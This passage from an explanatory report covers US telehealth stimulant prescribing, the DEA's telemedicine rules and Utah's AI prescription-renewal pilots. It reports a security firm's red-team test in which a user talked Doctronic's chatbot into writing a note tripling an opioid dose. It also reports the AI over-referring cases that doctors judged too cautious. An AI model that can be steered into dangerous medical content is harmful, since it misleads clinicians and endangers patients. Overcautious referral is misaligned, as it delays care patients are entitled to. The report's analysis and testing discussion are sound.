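CDC worried most about people who would turn to the illegal market. Counterfeit pills sold as Adderall can contain fentanyl, and DEA's laboratory tests had found a potentially lethal dose in seven out of ten seized illegal pills of all kinds, not just fake Adderall. A person used to pharmacy tablets would have little protection against even one contaminated pill. The advisory suggested that clinicians prescribe naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, to patients who had trouble getting their stimulants. It also warned of the risks of leaving ADHD untreated.

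This advisory is in some tension with the criminal case. Prosecutors were treating Done's prescriptions as drug dealing, while health officials were telling clinicians to avoid stigmatizing the people who had received them and to help them find new care. Both positions make sense if some of Done's patients had ADHD and others didn't. If only half of the 30,000 to 50,000 had it, 15,000 to 25,000 people would still have needed treatment, and their only recent diagnosis would have come from a company the government had just accused of falsifying diagnoses. A new doctor would have good reason to start the assessment again, which takes time that a patient with a week of pills left doesn't have. The other half could be at risk too, since people who misuse stimulants may also look for a replacement on the street.

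The estimate was a forecast of how many people might be affected, and CDC said the actual effect was still unknown. Done promised to keep operating, which may have spared many patients a sudden break in treatment. But even patients with valid prescriptions could have had trouble filling them if pharmacists had decided that telehealth prescriptions were no longer worth the risk. CDC told pharmacists that the indictment should not lead them to refuse all such prescriptions, and reminded them that the pandemic waiver was still in force.

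## The pandemic waiver and the DEA's 2026 rule

The pandemic waiver clearly allowed Cerebral and Done to grow as they did. It is much less clear that the waiver caused overprescribing in general, because psychiatrists and addiction clinics across the country worked under the same terms.

### A temporary measure that will last seven years

The Ryan Haight Act allowed DEA to create a special registration that would let approved practitioners prescribe controlled drugs remotely without an in-person examination. Foley & Lardner's *DEA Unveils Long-Overdue Special Registration for Telemedicine in Proposed Rule* (2025) recounts that Congress expected this registration soon after 2008 and, when nothing came, passed a law in 2018 that gave DEA until October 2019 to create it. DEA missed that deadline. It had no vetted group of remote prescribers when the pandemic began, so its waiver suspended the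 examination requirement for every practitioner it had registered.

It did this in two letters, dated March 25 and March 31, 2020. The letters also let practitioners prescribe with a DEA registration in only one state, although the law normally requires one in each state where their patients are. This exception gets less attention, but it must have been valuable to any company selling appointments nationwide.

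DEA first tried to tighten the waiver's terms in early 2023, shortly before the public health emergency ended. Mental health providers and telehealth companies objected that the proposal would keep patients from treatment, according to *DEA telemedicine rule settles prescribing flap* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026). DEA withdrew the proposal and began issuing extensions instead. McDermott Will & Schulte's *DEA extends telemedicine flexibilities controlled substance prescribing for 2026* and DEA's own notices list the dates.

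| DEA's action | How long the waiver then had to run |
|---|---|
| Letters of March 2020 | For the public health emergency |
| Two extensions, May and October 2023 | To December 31, 2024 |
| Third extension, November 2024 | To December 31, 2025 |
| Fourth extension, December 2025 | To December 31, 2026 |
| Final rule, November 2026 | To August 15, 2027 |

In June 2024 the DEA sent the White House budget office a draft of the special registration. Foley & Lardner says the draft was so unworkable that it was never published, but the firm advises telehealth businesses, so this is partly the industry's view. Each extension of the waiver spared patients a sudden loss of treatment but also kept emergency terms in place for another year, long after the emergency had ended.

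### What the waiver left in force

The waiver removed only one check. According to DEA (2025), it covered video appointments and, for the Schedule III to V narcotics that treat opioid addiction, also telephone calls. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out that each prescription still needed a legitimate medical purpose and had to comply with all other federal and state requirements.

Much of what Done did was improper even with the waiver in force. The DEA had let practitioners evaluate patients remotely, but they still had to evaluate them, so the waiver did not cover Brody's refills.

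The waiver was weak because DEA put nothing in place of the missing examination. Holland & Knight notes that the fourth extension added no documentation, registration or technology requirements. A new company could start prescribing Adderall by video without first submitting an application in which DEA might have asked how it paid its clinicians or whether they could refuse to prescribe.

DEA was more careful with buprenorphine, the treatment for opioid addiction. Its separate rule lets practitioners start the drug by telephone and prescribe up to six months' supply, according to the pharmacy boards' association (NABP), but requires the PDMP query and the pharmacist's identity check. That rule took effect only at the end of 2025. The American Society of Addiction Medicine's *DEA and HHS Extend COVID-Era Telemedicine Prescribing Flexibilities Through 2026* (2025) explains that the rule then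 ran alongside the waiver, so a prescriber could apparently still choose the waiver's looser terms.

### What an examination would have changed

If DEA had restored the in-person rule in 2021, an examination might have revealed high blood pressure or signs of drug use, but it would not have shown whether a patient had ADHD. The volunteers in the faking experiments produced convincing questionnaires, and their answers would have looked the same at an in-person visit. The rule also would not have stopped Done's automatic refills, because it requires only one examination per patient.

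The larger effect would have been on scale. Cerebral would have needed offices near its customers, which would have slowed its growth, and a patient trying one prescriber after another would have had to travel. Both obstacles would have existed even if nobody detected a lie. The travel would also have burdened honest patients, especially those who live far from a psychiatrist.

Cerebral's first-visit prescribing rate fell during 2021, and in May 2022 the company stopped prescribing most controlled drugs to new patients. The DEA's waiver for remote stimulant prescribing stayed the same throughout, so it can't explain either change. Clinicians' caution, pharmacies' refusals and the prospect of an investigation are better explanations.

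### Evidence from whole populations

The company cases can't show whether the waiver raised stimulant misuse nationwide. Surveys and medical registers cover far more people, but researchers can use each only to answer a narrower question.

The best estimate of how many people use these services comes from a national survey that the CDC ran in October and November 2023. *Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder Diagnosis, Treatment, and Telehealth Use in Adults* (Staley et al., 2024) estimates that 15.5 million US adults, or 6.0%, had a current ADHD diagnosis. About half of them were diagnosed as adults, about half had ever used telehealth for ADHD, and roughly a third were getting no treatment.

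The third of people with a diagnosis who are untreated count against the idea that anyone diagnosed now gets pills, but a survey taken at one moment can't show what telehealth caused. Someone misdiagnosed at Done would count as having ADHD, just like someone a hospital had assessed for hours. The number of adult diagnoses could also reflect either clinicians recognizing a disorder that schools had missed or accepting doubtful accounts of childhood symptoms.

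Comparing prescription counts before and after March 2020 has a different problem, because the waiver coincided with lockdowns and working from home, and heavy advertising soon followed. Breaking the figures down by age and sex is of limited help. If prescriptions rose most among young women, for example, that could reflect Cerebral's advertisements, some of which were aimed at them, or overdue diagnoses in women whose ADHD nobody had noticed at school.

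Shortages also distort the count. In CDC's survey, 71.5% of adults taking a stimulant had trouble filling a prescription in the past year because the drug was unavailable. When pharmacies run out, an extra prescription for one patient may leave another without the drug and barely change the national total of dispensed pills. A flat total would therefore not prove that prescribing had stayed careful.

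The most direct test would be to follow similar patients who started stimulants by video or in person and count how many in each group later misused them or became addicted. The result would depend heavily on where the patients were treated. In a hospital system, clinicians share records and don't earn more by approving more refills, so a reassuring result there would be weak evidence about a subscription company. *Exploring the Association Between Social Determinants of Health and Telehealth Utilization*, which analyzed the same CDC survey, describes the literature on ADHD and telehealth as largely narrative and policy-oriented.

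Research on the drugs themselves is stronger. *Prescription psychostimulants or atomoxetine and the risk of stimulant-related hospital admissions* used Swedish registers to study 132,666 adults who took a stimulant or atomoxetine, a non-stimulant ADHD drug, between 2008 and 2021. It compared each person's stimulant-related hospital visits in the six months after starting treatment with the six months before. Among the 3,161 people with a history of stimulant use disorder, the rate fell by 21% (95% confidence interval 1% to 38%). Among the rest it fell by 16%, though this could be due to chance.

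Comparing people with themselves removes the effect of anything constant, such as sex or upbringing, but not the effect of timing. If a hospital visit led some people to seek treatment, the months before treatment would look unusually bad and the drug would look safer than it is. Counting hospital visits also misses milder misuse and pills that patients gave to friends.

The Swedish study bears on the waiver, although it was not about telehealth. If starting these drugs doesn't, on average, lead to more hospital visits even among people with a history of stimulant addiction, easier access need not be dangerous in itself. Much depends on whether the people who get the drug resemble the Swedish patients, and a company that advertises to people looking for Adderall has no reason to expect that they will.

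### Why an average can miss a bad company

Even a large rise in misuse at one company would hardly show in national figures. Half of 15.5 million is about 7.75 million adults who have used telehealth for ADHD. Done's 100,000 patients would make up about 1.3% of them, if all were still diagnosed. Suppose (these rates are invented) that 10% of telehealth patients misuse their stimulants, but 40% of Done's do:

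0.987 × 10% + 0.013 × 40% ≈ 10.4%

An increase of 0.4 percentage points would be hard to detect in a survey but would mean 30,000 more people misusing the drug. So a national study could find remote prescribing about as safe as in-person prescribing even if Done did everything the jury convicted its leaders of.

Done was probably a small part of remote prescribing, so a rule designed around it would mostly affect other providers' patients. At 60 pills per prescription, the 37 million pills in the Done case come to about 620,000 prescriptions over several years. By the DEA's figures, prescribers issued more than 7 million controlled prescriptions without a prior in-person examination in 2024 alone. The comparison is rough because the two numbers cover different years and drugs.

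Some of those patients need buprenorphine, and easier remote access could plausibly save lives among them while harming stimulant users. Averaging the two groups together could hide these opposite effects. A person refused buprenorphine may go back to street opioids that contain fentanyl, while a person refused a stimulant may struggle at work.

### The 2025 proposal to register companies

In January 2025, the DEA proposed regulating telehealth companies as well as clinicians. Fierce Healthcare's *DEA proposes long-awaited special registration for telehealth prescribing* reports the agency's concern that online platforms might have financial incentives tied to prescriptions, fail to screen their clinicians properly, and make doctor shopping easier. Cerebral's admissions, published two months earlier, included an example of each problem.

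The proposal covered businesses that connect patients with clinicians by video, but not hospitals, clinics, insurers or local in-person practices. As Foley & Lardner set out, a business would have had to register if it met any one of four criteria:

- It advertised the prescribing of controlled drugs.
- It had a financial interest in how many controlled prescriptions its clinicians issued, or which kinds.
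- It influenced their prescribing decisions, for instance through quotas or by considering prescribing rates when it hired or paid them.
- It held the patients' prescriptions or medical records.

Cerebral and Done would each have met more than one of the criteria for platform registration. A registered platform would have had to oversee its clinicians' prescribing, take steps to prevent diversion, and disclose its ties to every specially registered clinician and online pharmacy it worked with. Nixon Peabody's *DEA announces proposed regulations on telemedicine prescribing of controlled substances* (2025) warned that platforms that failed to register would risk enforcement for illegal dispensing.

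The definition was very broad, though. Any properly run telehealth company keeps medical records, and a careful one also gives its clinicians prescribing guidelines, so a careful company would have met the definition as easily as Done. Registration would have given DEA a list of good and bad companies alike, and the power to demand safeguards from each.

Fierce Healthcare put the cost of registering a platform in all 50 states at more than $40,000. That is a serious expense for a small clinic but about a thousandth of what Done spent on social media advertising. A former DEA official nevertheless told the outlet that the proposal as a whole would "basically shut down telemedicine".

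Two other provisions would have hurt remote psychiatrists more. The first would have required clinician and patient to be in the same state whenever the clinician prescribed a Schedule II drug by telemedicine. The second would have required these prescriptions to make up less than half of the clinician's Schedule II total. A psychiatrist who worked entirely online could therefore have written none, and one who wrote 40 stimulant prescriptions a month for patients examined in person could have written at most 39 by telemedicine.

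That cap would have blocked most of what Brody did, but also a conscientious psychiatrist who spent an hour with each patient and called their parents. The American Psychiatric Association warned that the cap "could lead to significant disruptions in patient care", according to Psychiatric News' *New Rule Allows Controlled Substance Prescribing Via Telehealth—Permanently* (2026).

### The rule of November 2026

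The DEA received 6,475 comments on the proposal and issued its final rule on November 30, 2026. The rule takes effect on January 1, 2027, and creates two registrations for practitioners who prescribe to patients they haven't examined in person. The first covers Schedules III to V, which include buprenorphine and sedatives such as Xanax. The second, called the advanced registration, adds Schedule II, which includes stimulants.

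Only some specialties qualify for the advanced registration. Kuntz lists psychiatry, hospice care, palliative care, long-term care, pediatrics, neurology and oncology, the last of which DEA added after the proposal. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants can qualify if they are certified in the specialty or have a formal agreement with a physician who holds the registration.

Practitioners also need a telemedicine registration from the DEA for each state where they treat patients, unless they are exempt. Each registration costs $55 and lasts three years, so covering all 50 states would cost $2,750.

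Before prescribing, a prescriber must check the PDMPs of the patient's state, the prescriber's own state, any state that shares data with either by agreement, and any state where the prescriber has reason to believe the patient could fill the prescription. DEA's examples of the last group are neighboring states and places where the patient travels or lives for part of the year.

The new record-keeping and reporting requirements take effect later. From January 2028, each prescription must carry extra details, including a telemedicine registration number, and pharmacies must report these prescriptions to DEA. Practitioners must also keep identity records in patients' charts from that date, according to ATA Action (2026), the lobbying arm of the American Telemedicine Association. Practitioners' own annual reports begin in 2032.

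The waiver continues through August 15, 2027. DEA expects to open applications by June 15, which would leave about two months to apply. Anyone who applies by August 15 may keep prescribing while DEA considers the application.

### What DEA dropped, and why

DEA dropped the 50% cap, the same-state requirement, the registration of platforms and the nationwide PDMP check. The proposal would have required the nationwide check from the fourth year, but no national database existed, and DEA concluded that the check was impracticable after reading the comments and reviewing state law. The American Medical Association's *DEA strikes balance in telemedicine rule for controlled substances* had made the same objection and added that the check would burden physicians.

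This mattered less than the argument about it suggests. The proposal would have let practitioners who couldn't check every state keep checking a shorter list, and the final rule has a slightly longer version of that list. It adds states the patient travels to, but a practitioner usually learns of these by asking, and a patient who collects Adderall in a neighboring state is unlikely to mention going there. ATA Action objects to this standard for a different reason, which is that its members can't be sure when they have checked enough states.

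DEA gives no comparable reason in its executive summary for dropping platform registration. It says it is no longer pursuing the idea "at this time", which leaves room to try again. ATA Action counts the decision among its victories and says the four abandoned provisions would have forced clinicians to turn patients away. That argument is convincing for the cap and the same-state rule, but less so for platform registration, which did not limit how many patients a clinician could see. Some companies, however, might have closed rather than accept DEA as a regulator.

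Set against the failures at Cerebral and Done, the changes look like this:

| Failure | January 2025 proposal | 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribing targets, and pay that depended on prescriptions | The company registers and must oversee its clinicians' prescribing | Clinicians register, but the company does not |
| One patient getting stimulants from several clinicians | Identity checks, and PDMP queries in some states and later in all | Identity checks that accept more kinds of photo ID, and PDMP queries in some states |
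| Refills signed in 30 seconds with no conversation | Remote Schedule II prescriptions kept below half of each clinician's total | No such cap, but pharmacies report the prescriptions from 2028 |

The first row shows the most serious loss. Managers at both companies decided how to pay clinicians and what would happen to those who refused, and under the new rule those managers need nothing from DEA. Prosecutors can still charge them, as they did at Done, but prosecution comes late. Pharmacies stopped filling Done's prescriptions in 2022, but the arrests didn't come until 2024 and the sentences until 2026.

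The nationwide PDMP check would probably have made less difference in the Cerebral case, since a query in the patient's own state should have been enough. The new rule improves on the waiver by making that query a federal duty for remote prescribers.

Pharmacy reports could expose someone like Brody. The rule sets no new limit on the number of patients, which ATA Action welcomes, but a psychiatrist prescribing stimulants to thousands of people would stand out in the data if DEA looked. A company that spread the same refills over 200 clinicians would be harder to spot, because each would have a separate number and an ordinary workload. The list of affiliated clinicians that platforms would have had to disclose could have linked them.

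### Objections from both sides

There were good reasons to want stricter terms, and DEA was giving them in January 2025. Kuntz reports that public comments also raised concerns about stimulant overprescribing. DEA now relies more on the individual prescriber's qualifications, but Brody was a psychiatrist, and psychiatry is the first specialty on the list. He could presumably also have signed the agreements that let uncertified nurse practitioners prescribe. Specialist training makes honest mistakes less likely, but it does little to stop a clinician who doesn't look at the patient's record.

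ABHW (2026), the health insurers' mental health association, welcomed the main elements of the rule, even though Done's false claims had cost some insurers money. It said it had long supported remote prescribing with safeguards and without unnecessary in-person requirements.

Telehealth groups complain that the rule is too narrow. Primary care doctors can't get the advanced registration, so they will have to examine patients in person before starting them on a stimulant. A patient with no psychiatrist nearby may go untreated or turn to a subscription company whose psychiatrists work by video. The exclusion could make gaming easier if it pushes patients from a family doctor who has known them for years to a psychiatrist who doesn't know them.

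ATA Action also wanted DEA to tell pharmacists which warning signs should lead them to refuse a telemedicine prescription, and to protect those who follow that advice. DEA declined, so pharmacists who fear penalties may turn away honest patients, as CDC worried they would after the Done arrests. But an official list of warning signs would also have shown a company like Done what to avoid, and in 2022 pharmacies' freedom to refuse was one of the few checks that worked.

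### Where software fits

DEA's executive summary of the rule does not mention AI or software that makes prescribing decisions. Both registrations are for practitioners, and the advanced one depends on a medical specialty or professional certification, so a company could hardly obtain one for software. The rule also makes the registered person responsible for checking the PDMPs.

A registered psychiatrist could still use a program that interviews the patient and drafts the prescription, then sign the draft after reading it closely or after 30 seconds. Platform registration might have applied to the company behind the program, because its third criterion covered companies that influence clinical decisions through guidelines or protocols, and a program that drafts prescriptions surely does that. Without platform registration, DEA will have a record of who signed the prescription, but not necessarily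 of which company's software recommended it.

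## Utah's AI prescription renewals

DEA's new rule covers human practitioners and controlled drugs. State law mostly decides who may prescribe other drugs. In January 2026, Utah announced that an AI system could renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The system belongs to Doctronic, which runs a free medical chatbot and sells $39 video visits with doctors. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), no other state had approved a program that let an AI legally take part in renewal decisions.

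The AI is eventually supposed to send renewals to pharmacies without a clinician approving each one. Seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that doctors were still checking every case. So the results to date come from an AI that drafts decisions for a doctor to sign.

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it suspend particular state rules for one company at a time, an arrangement known as a regulatory sandbox. The office's *Draft Agreement* (2026) sets out the terms for Doctronic. Despite its title, it is the version the parties signed in October 2025.

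### How a renewal works

The patient opens an account on Doctronic's website. The agreement limits the service to Utah residents but describes no separate check of the patient's location at the time. An outside company such as CLEAR or ID.me then verifies the patient's identity to a federal standard. One stated purpose is to stop people from using several accounts to collect extra refills, a problem Cerebral's staff had warned about.

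Next, the patient photographs the pill bottle or an old prescription label. The software reads the drug, dose and name, and checks the name against the patient's verified identity. It also queries Surescripts, a national network that carries electronic prescriptions and supplies medication histories. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a doctor licensed in Utah.

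By this point the system has confirmed, partly from records the patient didn't write, who the patient is and that a clinician prescribed the drug. None of the online questionnaires of the Ryan Haight era verified nearly as much.

The AI then asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, other medicines and supplements, allergies, recent changes in health and any blood tests that are due. The system again depends heavily on the patient's word. Someone who suspects that a new symptom will mean a referral has a reason not to mention it. Hiding the symptom is gaming, but it is more like a Viagra customer hiding heart trouble than a student feigning ADHD, because the patient is the person most likely to be harmed by the lie.

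If the AI finds the renewal appropriate under clinical guidelines, it approves a supply of 30, 60 or 90 days. The prescription goes to the patient's chosen pharmacy with a label identifying it as AI-generated. The AI must refer the case to a doctor if the answers conflict, the case is complex or the patient may be having a problem with the drug. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a human at any point. The AI may not start a drug or change a dose. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video. Under the agreement, that number depends on the accepted standard of care for each drug.

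Unlike Done's automatic refills, a Doctronic renewal requires the patient to request it and answer questions first. Some ordinary clinics probably check less than this, since a covering doctor may approve a queue of refill requests after a brief look at each.

### The drug list

The agreement allows the AI to renew only 192 listed drugs, including blood pressure pills, statins, asthma inhalers, contraceptives and antidepressants. None are controlled substances. Utah probably had to exclude those, because a state office can't waive the federal rule that an individual practitioner must issue prescriptions for controlled substances.

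The agreement describes the eligible drugs as having "low abuse potential", but people still misuse some drugs that aren't legally controlled. The clearest case on the original list was a headache remedy that combines acetaminophen, caffeine and butalbital. Butalbital, a barbiturate sedative that can cause dependence, is a controlled substance on its own, but the DEA has long exempted this combination. The list also includes several muscle relaxants, the antidepressant bupropion, the anti-nausea drug promethazine and the diarrhea treatment loperamide. Some people misuse each of these, though far less than stimulants or opioids. Gabapentin, a nerve-pain drug that several states regulate more tightly because of misuse, is not on the list.

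Utah has since removed butalbital, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The office gives no reason there, and the only other removal it mentions is flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug.

The remaining drugs seem to pose a small risk. Shops sell loperamide without a prescription, so nobody needs to deceive an AI to get it. For the others, a person must already have a prescription in their own name, so the program is of little use to someone looking for a new supply. It could help someone who already misuses a muscle relaxant keep getting it for a few more months by reporting pain they no longer have. The PDMP wouldn't usually reveal this because it tracks controlled drugs, so detecting it depends on the Surescripts query and the eventual visit to a clinician.

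### The doctors' review

Under the original terms, a Utah-licensed doctor had to review the AI's decisions for the first 250 patients before any prescription reached a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors would review every decision afterwards. From then on they would look at 5–10% of renewals each month. (Fierce Healthcare describes the second phase as a 10% sample, which may be a mistake or a later change.)

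The office later lengthened the first phase by requiring each group of drugs to reach 250 prescriptions separately. The office must still approve the move to the second phase. If these groups match the nine drug classes in the agreement, doctors will check at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance instead of 250.

The number of patients matters for catching rare problems. If one patient in 1,000 tried to game the system (an invented rate), there would be a 78% chance (0.999²⁵⁰) that none of the first 250 patients did. With 2,250 patients, that chance would fall to 11%. Even then, the office would learn very little from a single deceptive patient, and the doctor might not notice the deception.

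The agreement lists measures, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no thresholds for them, while Utah's later pilots do. Legion Health, which also renews prescriptions, must reach agreement rates of more than 98% and then 99%, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Nolla Health, whose AI writes first prescriptions for acne, has a lower threshold but requires two doctors for each case.

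| Pilot | Review before the pharmacy gets the prescription | Agreement needed to move on | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic (renewals) | One doctor, originally for 250 patients, now for 250 prescriptions in each drug group | No figure in the original agreement | Every decision for the next 1,000 patients, then 5–10% a month |
| Legion Health (renewals) | One doctor, for 250 requests | Over 98% | Every decision for the next 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement needed, then a monthly random sample |
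| Nolla Health (acne) | Two independent doctors, for hundreds of cases | At least 95%, with no missed safety exclusions | Weekly reviews, then at least 10% a month |

Two of Doctronic's measures are reminiscent of Cerebral: the share of eligible requests that the AI approves and, planned for the third phase, patient satisfaction. Both are reasonable to track, but a patient whom the AI correctly refuses will probably give it a poor score, and Cerebral's trouble began when managers turned a similar approval rate into a target. Utah has set no target for either measure, and Doctronic must report both its approvals and its refusals to the state each month.

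Every prescription carries a licensed doctor's name, but once the advance reviews end, that doctor may not have seen the renewal. In the agreement, the state's licensing division promises not to enforce several rules on unprofessional conduct against a doctor who relies on the AI, has no direct contact with the patient and acts solely as the named prescriber. Injured patients can still sue. In its FAQ, the office says the licensing standards for these doctors are "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with the agreement.

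### The first five months

Before the pilot, Doctronic's main evidence was a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of visits, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Both of Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study, and handling urgent-care visits is a different task from renewing long-term prescriptions.

Utah published results from the pilot's first five months in May 2026. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Doctronic's own physicians reviewed these decisions. They agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a blood test, for the other 9%. They agreed with 69% of the referrals and thought the other 31% were too cautious. The state has since started an independent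 review.

Out of 100 requests, the doctors would have questioned about six renewals and nine referrals. An overcautious referral delays the patient's request somewhat, but a doctor then takes up the case. This is an advantage over a system that can only approve or refuse.

In its summary of the data, the state welcomed the overcaution and said the office was not rushing to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That might well be right for patients with stable blood pressure, but it would change the system the doctors had been checking, so their earlier agreement rate would no longer fully apply.

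Fierce Healthcare also reports a more favorable figure. A second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. This method favors the AI, because apparently no second doctor reviewed the cases where the first agreed with it, and some of those renewals would presumably have failed a second review. The State of Utah makes a fairer comparison in its slides for the licensing board, reporting that doctors agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with one another.

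The published results give percentages but not the number of renewals, and Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If doctors had reviewed 250 requests, including 180 recommended renewals, a result of 91% would be consistent with a true rate of about 86% to 94%. Legion's threshold allows fewer than five disagreements in 250 requests, while Doctronic's rate would produce about 22.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the cases where its AI and its doctors disagreed, and placed none above "minor-to-moderate risk". This is mildly reassuring, but a doctor had approved each of those prescriptions, so the AI had little chance to cause harm on its own. The office also said it did not yet have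 robust evidence of benefits.

None of these figures measures how well the system handles patients who lie. The reviewing doctors judged whether a renewal was appropriate given the information the AI had gathered. If a patient denied having side effects, the doctor read the same denial and would probably have agreed with the AI, so the agreement rate could reach 100% even if the system caught no lies.

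### Mindgard's test

In March 2026 the security firm Mindgard reported that it had gotten Doctronic's chatbot to write a clinical note that tripled a patient's opioid dose. Doctronic replied that such text doesn't authorize anything and that the Utah pilot can't renew controlled drugs.

Doctronic is right that Mindgard obtained a note, not a prescription, and that opioids aren't on the pilot's list. The AI isn't authorized to change the dose even of a listed drug. The state says that it has "hard stops" against dispensing controlled substances. If these are true hard checks, persuading the model to write something different would not get anyone an opioid.

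Still, the test showed that a user could get the chatbot to write dangerous medical content just by talking to it. A doctor who trusted such a note before a short video visit might be misled. The list of permitted drugs blocks oxycodone completely, but it doesn't show whether a particular patient should still be taking a permitted drug, such as a blood thinner. The AI has to judge that from a conversation, which a patient may also be able to steer.

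The office responded that the test had identified "potential vulnerabilities under adversarial usage" and that the pilot's guardrails substantially limited the likelihood of harm to typical users. That is probably true, but Mindgard was testing adversarial use. The identity check, the prescription record and (for now) the doctor protect the program against adversarial users better than anything in the chatbot does.

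Mindgard sells this sort of testing, so it gains from alarming results, just as Doctronic gains from playing them down. A commercial motive doesn't make the finding false. The bigger limitation is that one success shows only that something can happen. Measuring how often it would happen takes controlled tests over many conversations.

### Objections from doctors

In a letter dated April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the program immediately. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only once the system was live. It also argued that a refill is a medical decision, because someone has to check each time whether the dose is still right, the drug still works, and any side effects or interactions have appeared. Patients who keep renewing without that assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

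The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials pointed out that a doctor was reviewing every renewal and that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. They noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, and said in a footnote that the board should have made such a recommendation in a public meeting. The board is only advisory, so the pilot continued.

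The state's main answer was valid for the first phase, but it did not settle whether the program would be safe later, when doctors would see most renewals after the fact or not at all. The board, however, compared the AI with a careful doctor who reassesses the patient at every refill. If many refills in practice get only a few seconds of a covering doctor's attention, the AI's questions could be an improvement.

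In its letter, the board worried about honest patients whose condition had changed and did not mention patients who lie. But information that doesn't come from the patient would address both problems. A blood test, for example, would reveal failing kidneys whether the patient was hiding the problem or didn't know about it.

The two sides have since set up a working group, and the office now takes new proposals to it before approving them. Other doctors have remained wary. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine physicians and students, and its Utah chapter wrote to the board to express concern and ask for strong safeguards. TechTarget also cites the Stanford scholar Michelle Mello, who warned of "scope creep", where the vendor of an AI system already in use may be able to make large changes without the scrutiny it faced at the start.

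### Whether to require health records

Critics also objected that Doctronic's AI could work without the patient's medical record. Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy dispensed but not why a doctor prescribed them or what has happened to the patient since. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated May 6, acknowledged that a full record could add blood tests, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and hospital notes. The record could also contain a clinician's suspicion that the patient was diverting drugs.

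The office considered three options. The first would allow the AI to renew a drug only if it could retrieve the patient's record from another provider, or if the patient agreed to a free video appointment with a Doctronic clinician. Under the second, Doctronic would recommend these steps at the first or second visit, and if the patient declined, it would record the reason and proceed. The third was to change nothing. The office recommended the second option.

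The office's strongest argument was that patients can already get refills in other ways without anyone checking their full records. In Utah, a pharmacist can dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug from the pharmacy's own files, for 30 days or the quantity last supplied. Emergency departments and telehealth companies also often prescribe without a full history. The office admitted that the comparison is limited. An emergency doctor can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may know them, while Doctronic's AI exchanges text with a stranger. Past records are also most useful for long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats.

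The office feared that a hard requirement would exclude people, and cited an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. But those people could have taken the free video appointment instead. The requirement would have excluded only patients who could not or would not do either, probably a much smaller group.

The office also argued that the drug list already left out the drugs for which records matter most, including any that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet later in the same memorandum it proposed that patients on the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel should have current laboratory results on file before a refill, and that patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone should have a blood test. All four drugs were on the list. These extra conditions are sensible, but they weaken the claim that the list already excluded drugs that need monitoring.

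The office also relied on the fact that doctors were reviewing every renewal, which will no longer be true when the pilot enters its second phase.

An optional check is a particularly poor defense against gaming because the people it would expose can decline it. A patient whose last doctor wrote "suspected diversion" in the file has good reason to cite privacy, but so do many patients with nothing to hide. British rules on contacting a patient's GP leave a similar gap, but they require the prescriber to justify prescribing without that contact. The risk is tolerable for Utah's current list because few of the drugs attract people who would sell or misuse them, but an optional check would be a serious flaw in any program that included stimulants.

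The memorandum also criticized Doctronic's terms of service, in which the company said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The office wanted that clause deleted. In slides for the board, the state later listed clearer liability terms and better requirements on records among its improvements to the pilot.

### First prescriptions for acne

The original agreement ran until October 2026. The office says in its FAQ that any continuation would need a new decision, but does not say what it decided. On October 5 it announced three more pilots: Nolla Health's acne service, prescription renewals by a third company (August AI), and an exercise program for pelvic floor problems. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that all three could eventually run without human review.

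Nolla's pilot goes further than Doctronic's, in which a clinician has already chosen the drug. Nolla's AI assesses the patient's acne and recommends a treatment. At first, two Utah-licensed doctors must independently approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. The AI can prescribe only creams and gels, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not prescribe pills, and the rules specifically exclude isotretinoin (Accutane). It must also turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne.

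Hardly anyone would lie to get acne gel for resale. Patients are more likely to lie about their age, since acne is most common in teenagers and the pilot excludes nearly all of them. A proper identity check would expose a false age like the one Ryan Haight gave, but the pregnancy exclusion would still depend mostly on the patient's answer.

The state has also signed contracts with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and several companies to test AI tools and report back, according to Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). The office says that independent auditors and academic health organizations will review the new pilots' decision logs and stress-test their safeguards. If those tests include people who lie to the AI about their health, they will provide the evidence missing from the Doctronic results.

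### Other states and federal law

Arizona, Texas and Delaware also have sandboxes, and Wyoming was preparing one in January 2026. A sandbox makes this kind of program possible, but none of these states appears to have let an AI prescribe yet. Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona.

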